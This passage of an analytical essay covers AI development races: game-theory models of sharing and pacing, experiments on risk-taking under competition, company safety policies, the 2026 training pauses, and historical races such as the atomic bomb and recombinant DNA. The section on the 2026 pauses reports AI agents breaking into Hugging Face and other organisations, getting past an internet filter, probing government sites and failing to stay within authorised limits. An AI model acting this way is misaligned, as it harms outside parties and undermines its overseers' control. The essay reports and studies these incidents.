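A distant leader stops sharing because it gains more by withholding discoveries. In this example, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it, so withholding one gains the leader 0.45 per period permanently. The laggard would then return to research, but the expected failures would reduce the leader's payoff by only 0.25 per period, and only until the race ended. A close laggard might also reach transformative AI first, which would reduce the leader's payoff far more.

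Higher stakes can therefore make a pact possible. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader prefers to stop sharing at every distance. In other cases a large lead prevents a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up on its own. If failures do enough harm, even a leader far ahead will keep sharing to avoid them.

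It may seem simpler for the leader to pay its rival to stop. But the leader's advantage would then grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would resume racing before it fell that far behind. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal may never start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise. (Stafford and Trager also find cases where only payments work.)

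The pact can work even when monitoring is poor. If the laggard can do research in secret, it still has little reason to cheat when transformative AI is far off or failures would do great damage. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. But the laggard couldn't tell whether a leader that stopped sharing had run out of discoveries or was cheating, so bad luck could end the pact.

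The model leaves out some of the hardest parts of such a deal. It assumes the laggard can use what it receives without risk of failure, and it includes no choice about how carefully to do research. The laggard also has to accept that its rival will win. A state that saw defeat as a threat to its survival would need much more than older technology in return.

### What the nuclear bargain achieved

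Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a treaty that aimed only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology.

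In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may partly explain this, though American security guarantees also gave many countries a reason not to build them. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that help with civilian nuclear technology made recipients more likely to pursue weapons, and that joining the treaty made countries less likely to start a weapons programme. So help seems safer when it comes with inspections and a commitment not to build weapons.

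The United States has been more selective about sharing ways to protect the weapons themselves. In the 1960s, it began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from detonating without the right code. American officials discussed the idea in public, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. In the 1970s, American scientists helped France by listening to its plans and indicating when the French were on the wrong track.

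In the 1990s, however, the United States reportedly refused a Chinese request for help with such locks because it feared revealing too much about its weapon designs. It was much more willing to help Russia transport and store its weapons safely, and supplied armoured blankets, secure containers and improved railway wagons. After 2001 it also helped Pakistan guard its arsenal with training and equipment such as night-vision goggles, but reportedly didn't provide the locks. Pakistani officials also had reason to be wary of foreign locks, which might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons.

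Fences and containers protect a weapon from the outside, so one side can help a rival with them without knowing how the rival's weapon works. A good lock is built deep into the weapon so that a thief can't bypass it, and helping a rival fit one might require each side to reveal part of its design. The general idea of a lock is easier to share, but the rival then has to work out the details itself.

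Even these measures could lead to some risk compensation. A government that trusted its locks might station its weapons in more places or keep more of them ready to fire.

### Publishing every capability finding

Gan's proposal for complete openness would remove the reason to race by having laboratories share capability findings rather than safety techniques. If one of three open laboratories does more research, all three arrive sooner, but the time saved and the added danger are each a third of what they would be if all three did more. The laboratory therefore faces the same trade-off between danger and delay as under the common rule.

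Even a short delay before publication would restore some of the competition. By Gan's formula, a three-month lead would multiply a laboratory's odds against each rival by about 1.25. The arrangement would also be hard to start, because a laboratory that was already ahead would have to give up its lead. Stafford and Trager's pact avoids this by letting the leader stay ahead.

### What AI companies share

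AI companies have mostly shared tests, tools and warnings. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. In October, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to look for harmful behaviour in other models. OpenAI released models that other developers can use to check content against safety rules the developers set.

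OpenAI could test Anthropic's models without learning how Anthropic had trained them. Such tests also seem less likely to speed up development than a technique that makes shortcuts less dangerous, because they mainly reveal faults. But a company that could test its models faster might release them sooner.

The White House Accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories to meet regularly and set safety standards. Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Under the accord, a company whose auditor found a dangerous fault could therefore keep it secret from a rival whose system might have the same fault.

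## What experiments and the conduct of AI companies show

Experiments can test the models' predictions that competition leads people to take more risk and that a higher chance of a shared loss leads them to take less. Researchers have studied races and shared losses separately, but there appears to be no published experiment in which people race for a prize while facing a disaster that would hit all of them.

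### People in a race with private risk

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

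The winner then risked losing all its earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round | Unsafe choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

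The predictions reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* come from a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. People responded far less to the risk than this model predicts. The planned comparison between the 60% and 90% groups found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). People's choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they raced.

Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference in Unsafe choices isn't statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

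People may have taken so many risks even at 90% because, under the rules, a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the 100-point prize at a 10% risk of a setback. The expected total is 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. By one estimate, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. The effect is about half as large in the preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

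The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Position was statistically significant in only one of four regressions. In that regression, if both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 43%. If a player had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, being further ahead went with slightly more risk-taking.

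Each setback hit only one player, so the experiment didn't test whether a shared loss restrains competitors. Making it hit both players would hardly change the game, because the loser of a nine-round race has fewer than 20 points to lose. To test the theory, experimenters would have to start each player with something valuable, perhaps 100 points, that either player's disaster could destroy.

### Groups that face a shared loss

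*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with a shared loss but no race. Players in groups of six each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. Players kept whatever they hadn't contributed if the fund reached €120, but risked losing all of that money if it fell short.

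| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each keeps, if all give €20 | Each expects to keep, if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | One in ten |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | Half |

People did take more precaution when the disaster was likelier. But at 90%, half the groups failed even though their members would have kept five times as much by succeeding. This is what can happen in a stag hunt when players don't trust one another to contribute. (Milinski and colleagues varied how likely the loss was, not how large, so their result says less about the effect of raising D.)

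These groups knew exactly how much was enough to avert catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, report that in earlier experiments, players still cooperated when they didn't know how bad a catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know what would trigger it.

We can see why by changing Milinski's game. Suppose falling short always destroys between 80% and 100% of each player's savings, but nobody knows exactly how much. The average loss is still 90%, so players who care only about averages have no reason to change what they give.

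Suppose instead that players have a 90% chance of losing everything if the group misses the target, but the target could be anywhere between €60 and €180. If everyone gives €20, a player who gives €2 less raises the chance of failure by less than two percentage points and raises their own expected payoff from €11 to €11.80. Everyone has the same reason to give less, so contributions settle at about €12 each, which gives the group roughly a one in ten chance of reaching the target.

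A little uncertainty about the target does not undermine cooperation. If the target were within about €9 of €120, the group could aim for the top of the range and no member would gain by giving less. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and their experiment strongly supported this.

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds of its possible values. Groups did better when members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that an uncertain threshold still leads to more cooperation than no threshold.

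Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can pace themselves, but in their model both firms know exactly where the danger begins. AI companies don't know where it begins, or even the odds that it begins at any given point, so pacing themselves is probably harder than in the model. Agreeing on a limit wouldn't be enough, because going slightly past it would barely raise the chance of disaster, and that small added risk might not deter a company. The agreement would also need a way to detect and punish small breaches.

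### Language models in the same games

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play Milinski's game, each in groups of six copies of itself. Four of the five gave almost the same amount at low risk as at high risk. Four also gave an average of at least 18 of their 40 units when there was no danger. Several could work out which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, but didn't act on the answer. When the instructions said that only a player's own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 8 units at a 10% risk and 20 at a 90% risk, but no other model responded nearly as much.

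In the race with private risk, seven models chose Unsafe between 17% and 83% of the time over the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people. *Humans Are More Diverse* also tested whether a small model understood the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. In races with three to five players, adding rivals had no consistent effect. Language models therefore seem to be poor substitutes for human competitors, and their choices are weak evidence for or against the theory.

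One of Huynh and colleagues' results is relevant to races because it depends mostly on how the game works. They simulated a process in which models that earn more replace those that earn less. The disaster threatens everyone in a group equally, so whoever gives least comes out ahead, much as the shared loss cancels out in Tan's comparison. When the population was a single group and the risk was 90%, the groups this process produced reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In a population of 30, the process favoured a model that gave its fair share. A shared loss may therefore do little to restrain competitors who care mainly about beating one another.

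### Safety policies that mention rivals

Two leading AI companies have made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

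Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which capabilities are public and the top team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

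Both policies are good evidence that the companies think competition limits how careful they can be. They are weaker evidence that competition makes the companies less careful, because a company might want to drop an expensive promise anyway and use its rivals as a respectable excuse.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says that after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

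In September, OpenAI also paused the training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Press Trust of India linked this to the agent that got past an internet filter, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government sites. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

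In each case, the company had found a problem with its own systems. None of these decisions was clearly a response to a rival's restraint. Anthropic announced its pause about two weeks after OpenAI did, but Anthropic's own breaches are enough to explain the pause. There is also little public evidence that rivals slowed down when OpenAI did. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September, although both companies had presumably made most of the relevant decisions much earlier.

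The pauses show that a company can hold back alone for a short time, which can happen even in an intense race. Under Gan's formula, falling two weeks behind two equal rivals would lower a laboratory's chance of winning only from 33.3% to 32.5%. A year-long pause would be a much better test.

The pauses also fit the conclusion drawn from Tan's model that evidence of its own systems failing should restrain a company more than warnings about how bad a disaster would be. But there are simpler explanations. Even a company with no rivals would want to stop agents that were attacking outsiders, because it could face lawsuits, lose customers or have its own computers damaged. Government scrutiny may also have contributed. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and a Senate investigation of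 OpenAI followed in September.

We can't separate these motives using public announcements, and the announcements also leave out shortcuts and any restraint that companies kept quiet. We would learn more from seeing a company that had not had an accident slow down after confirming that a rival had slowed down. Internal records of what each company had planned before its rival acted would also help.

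### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require.

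Altman's promise is the clearest example here of one company's commitment following another's. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing down, so the promise is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. Anthropic made no similar commitment to slow down alone, as the models would predict for a company that expected its rivals to carry on. The evaluators could still help slow the pace by revealing each company's progress to its rivals sooner.

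But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A leading company might therefore support a slower pace to keep its lead, even if it isn't very worried about a disaster.

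### The White House Accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. As Gan describes it, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but the accord sets no penalties for now.

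Outside pressure probably helped bring about the accord, since the accord followed the summer's incidents and the government was a party to it. But that pressure didn't favour a slower race. Trump had dismissed calls for AI guardrails two weeks before the signing, and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The companies may have found the accord easy to accept because its terms are the same for all six and, as Gan stresses, it leaves each free to choose its own speed. This fits the models, in which competitors accept precautions more readily if their rivals take them too, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the companies wanted to reassure the public without giving up much. The accord will be a better test of the models if an auditor finds a serious fault in one company's system just as a rival is about to release a competing one, because delaying the release would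 then reduce that company's chance of winning.

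## Past technology races that endangered everyone

Older technology races ran for years, and historians can now read many of the records that governments once kept secret. Most of the evidence about the AI companies' pauses in 2026, which lasted weeks, is still private.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to design an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

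Hans Bethe did the first calculation. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says he found ignition "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. In 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602.

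They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusing nitrogen with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. A fire can spread only if the gain is larger. Even after deliberately exaggerating how readily nitrogen fuses, they found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The losses came closest to the gains at more than 100 billion degrees, where they were still about 1.6 times as large. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken all the energy in more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, while the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

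Konopinski and his co-authors still recommended further work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) finds their argument convincing but points out that it provides no basis for calculating a probability.

### Compton's three in a million

This makes a famous figure hard to explain. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck, and infers that he did give her the figure. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and in 2000 he suggested through an intermediary that Compton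 had made the number up. The figure is therefore no evidence of how dangerous the test was, and at most suggests how much danger Compton would have tolerated.

If he did set that limit, it was strict compared with the war's death toll but lax compared with ordinary rules on radiation hazards. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Kent calculates that a limit consistent with the radiation rules would be about one in a million billion per year, even ignoring future generations.

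The limit also implies very low enmity. If stopping the project had raised the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points, someone who would accept a risk of three in a million to avoid that increase would have an enmity of 0.00003. The models above mostly use values between 0.5 and 1. Someone who thinks a disaster would end humanity may be far more cautious than those values imply.

Compton's reasoning had a gap because, as Ord points out, a German bomb could have started the same fire. If ignition had been possible and Germany had been about to test a bomb, stopping the American project would have saved nobody, which is why the disaster cancels out in Tan's comparison. Compton's preference for defeat makes sense only if he expected the Germans to fail or to notice the danger themselves. The Germans did notice a similar danger. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled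 that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a nuclear chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted".

Competition probably did not make the Americans less careful about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, fear of Germany led Compton and Oppenheimer to press ahead while they tried to quantify the risk. But the calculations took only a few physicists' time, so doing them properly hardly slowed the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues say Teller urged delay and stayed worried until after the test, which conflicts with Bethe's account. The race more clearly reduced outside checking, because secrecy ruled out any external review. Ord suggests that a separate team should at least have analysed the problem independently.

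### A rival that had already given up

German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so the Allies had good reason to fear that Germany was ahead. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme to build a bomb. *Are you really in a race?*, an online essay about mistaken arms races, gives three reasons: a bomb would have taken three or four years, the war effort needed the labour and materials elsewhere, and Heisenberg could not rule out a runaway reaction. The first two reasons seem sufficient by themselves, and the story about Heisenberg depends heavily on Speer's memoirs, published decades later.

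By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million on the atomic bomb in the three years before it fully committed to the project and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Almost all of the spending therefore came after Germany had dropped out of the race, as did the sabotage at Vemork.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans did not accept this. Arjun Makhijani recounts that an American committee warned that August that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war was long. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, became convinced that Germany would not get the bomb first only around the end of November 1944, after investigators had followed the advancing armies into Europe. The historian Stan Norris gives this date in a comment on Wellerstein's *The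 “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), and adds that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news so that his scientists would keep working.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he says that he had joined only to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and that Groves had remarked in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Others hoped to shorten the war with Japan or feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

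Rotblat's own motives for leaving may have been more mixed. Wellerstein relays biographer Andrew Brown's argument that British officials pushed Rotblat out to settle a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists. Rotblat also stayed for eight months after hearing Groves's remark. But his account of why others stayed doesn't depend on why he left, and it fits what happened. The German threat had started the project, but by late 1944 it had other uses and its own momentum.

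The rush to test the atomic bomb continued after Germany surrendered. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that the organisers wanted to test it in time for President Truman's negotiations with Stalin at Potsdam. On 16 July 1945 they waited only about an hour and a half for a thunderstorm to pass, although rain could have brought fallout down nearby, and they did not warn people living in the area. The Potsdam deadline seems to have reduced precautions against fallout more than the German threat ever reduced precautions against igniting the atmosphere.

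*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the cost. Starting the project was still defensible, since nobody could rule out defeat by a nuclear-armed Hitler. The more worrying mistake came later, when the project continued almost unchanged after good news arrived about Germany's nuclear program.

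### Castle Bravo and the harm to bystanders

The United States had a real rival in the race for the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union. In 1952 the United States tested a fusion device too large for any aircraft to deliver, and in August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a less powerful but more practical bomb that drew some of its energy from fusion. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a more compact device, in a test called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands.

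The designers expected an explosion equivalent to 5 or 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equivalent to 15 million. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily, and the designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons can also split lithium-7, producing tritium and another neutron. Ord reports that lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6.

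Ord uses this error to question physicists' confidence in the ignition calculations, which they made when they knew less about fusion. This is a good argument for outside review, but the bomb's designers left out a reaction because they thought it was negligible, whereas Konopinski and his co-authors assumed that nitrogen was more reactive than anyone believed. To make the same kind of mistake, they would have had to overlook a different reaction.

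The winds had become less favourable overnight, but the commanders went ahead with the test. Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited atolls to the east, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap. The dust also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 of the crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September.

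Waiting a day for better winds would have made little difference in a race that lasted years, so competition is a poor explanation for this decision. A better explanation may be that the islanders and fishermen bore most of the harm and had no say in the test.

Their suffering helped create political pressure to stop testing, which the competing governments had not put on each other. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks, and millions of people in Japan signed petitions. Researchers later found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The Cuban missile crisis gave both governments another reason to reduce tension, and in August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests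 in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so that part of the ban needed no inspectors. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, but did so underground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was a common rule that greatly reduced the harm to bystanders without requiring either superpower to give up the race, which is probably why both accepted it.

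### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. The United States had announced in November 1969 that it would end its programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built what *Are you really in a race?* describes as the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The essay attributes this partly to a belief that the Americans were cheating and were ahead in genetics. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme, later wrote that he gave up this belief only after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, American intelligence had fed the Soviet Union false reports that a secret American programme was continuing. If so, the United States helped provoke the programme it later feared. But the belief also suited Soviet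 scientists and officials whose budgets depended on it, so it may have been partly an excuse.

In April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Alibek, who was not there, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. We can't tell whether pressure to produce weapons contributed to that mistake. Secrecy made the mistake harder to learn from, because the government blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

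The disaster stayed local because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but the Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which does. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the virus behind the 1977–78 influenza epidemic probably came from a laboratory, though a vaccine trial is as plausible a source as weapons research. The Soviet Union made biological weapons despite the risk of infecting its own people.

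### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or new resistance to antibiotics, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists, several of them leaders in the field, published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone these experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The measures included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside them. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause.

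Competing laboratories had several reasons to comply with the pause. It was short, covered only some experiments, and applied equally to the scientists who had proposed it. Biologists won credit by publishing, which would have exposed any breach. Government agencies paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. Many scientists also feared that politicians would impose harsher rules if researchers did not restrain themselves, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be liable for accidents. Laboratories also stood to make little money from the technology yet.

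In 1977, while several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work. A Harvard group that needed a maximum-containment laboratory had to take its experiments to Porton Down, a British centre for defence against chemical and biological weapons. Scientists working with the company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which was exempt from the strictest safety rules, and in 1978 they became the first of the groups to produce human insulin. The rules affected who could move fastest, which gave competitors a reason to look for ways around them.

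The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them substantially in 1979, after experiments had shown that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory and that putting a tumour virus's DNA into bacteria made it less infectious. The danger was smaller than scientists had feared, but they could not have known this in 1974. The case is good evidence that competitors can keep to a short pause when they can see one another's work, but much weaker evidence that they would keep to a long one with a fortune at stake.

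### Comparing the races

| Race | What the contestants believed about the rival | What the rival was doing | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany might be ahead | It had given up its crash programme | Tan's comparison, in which either side could cause the disaster |
| Hydrogen bomb | The Soviet Union was close behind | It was | A harm that falls mostly on bystanders, later limited by a common rule |
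| Biological weapons | The United States was secretly cheating | It had stopped | Fudenberg and Koh's race between rivals who can't see each other stop |
| Recombinant DNA | Other laboratories would also pause | They did | Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, with progress in plain view |

In two of the four cases, one side raced against a programme that the other had abandoned. The United States made similar mistakes about Soviet missiles, as described earlier, and about Soviet bombers. *Are you really in a race?* reports that American estimates in the mid-1950s put the Soviet long-range bomber fleet in the hundreds. The Soviet Union built only 93 of these bombers, while the American fleet grew to more than 2,500.

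States have also underestimated their rivals. The United States expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. We can't tell from these examples how often states overestimate their rivals, because they come from an essay that looked for mistaken races. But an overestimate can be especially harmful, because racing against an imaginary rival can help create a real one. For example, Soviet spies at Los Alamos obtained much of what the Americans had learned while racing Germany.

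The historical record also understates the danger, because nobody would be left to write about a race that killed everyone. If there had been ten races, each with a 20% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 11%. Any surviving historians would find ten races and no catastrophe, just as they would if every race had been safe. Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence of safety, since historians are more likely to exist if the danger was low. Even so, surviving ten races would be much less reassuring than watching ten safe flights from the ground, where an observer would live to record a crash.

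Physicists have sometimes found evidence that avoids this problem. Kent describes how researchers assessing a particle collider argued that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon in 4.5 billion years. For a technology with no natural counterpart, smaller accidents are probably the best substitute, because people survive to report them. But governments often hide these accidents, as the Soviet Union did with the one at Sverdlovsk.
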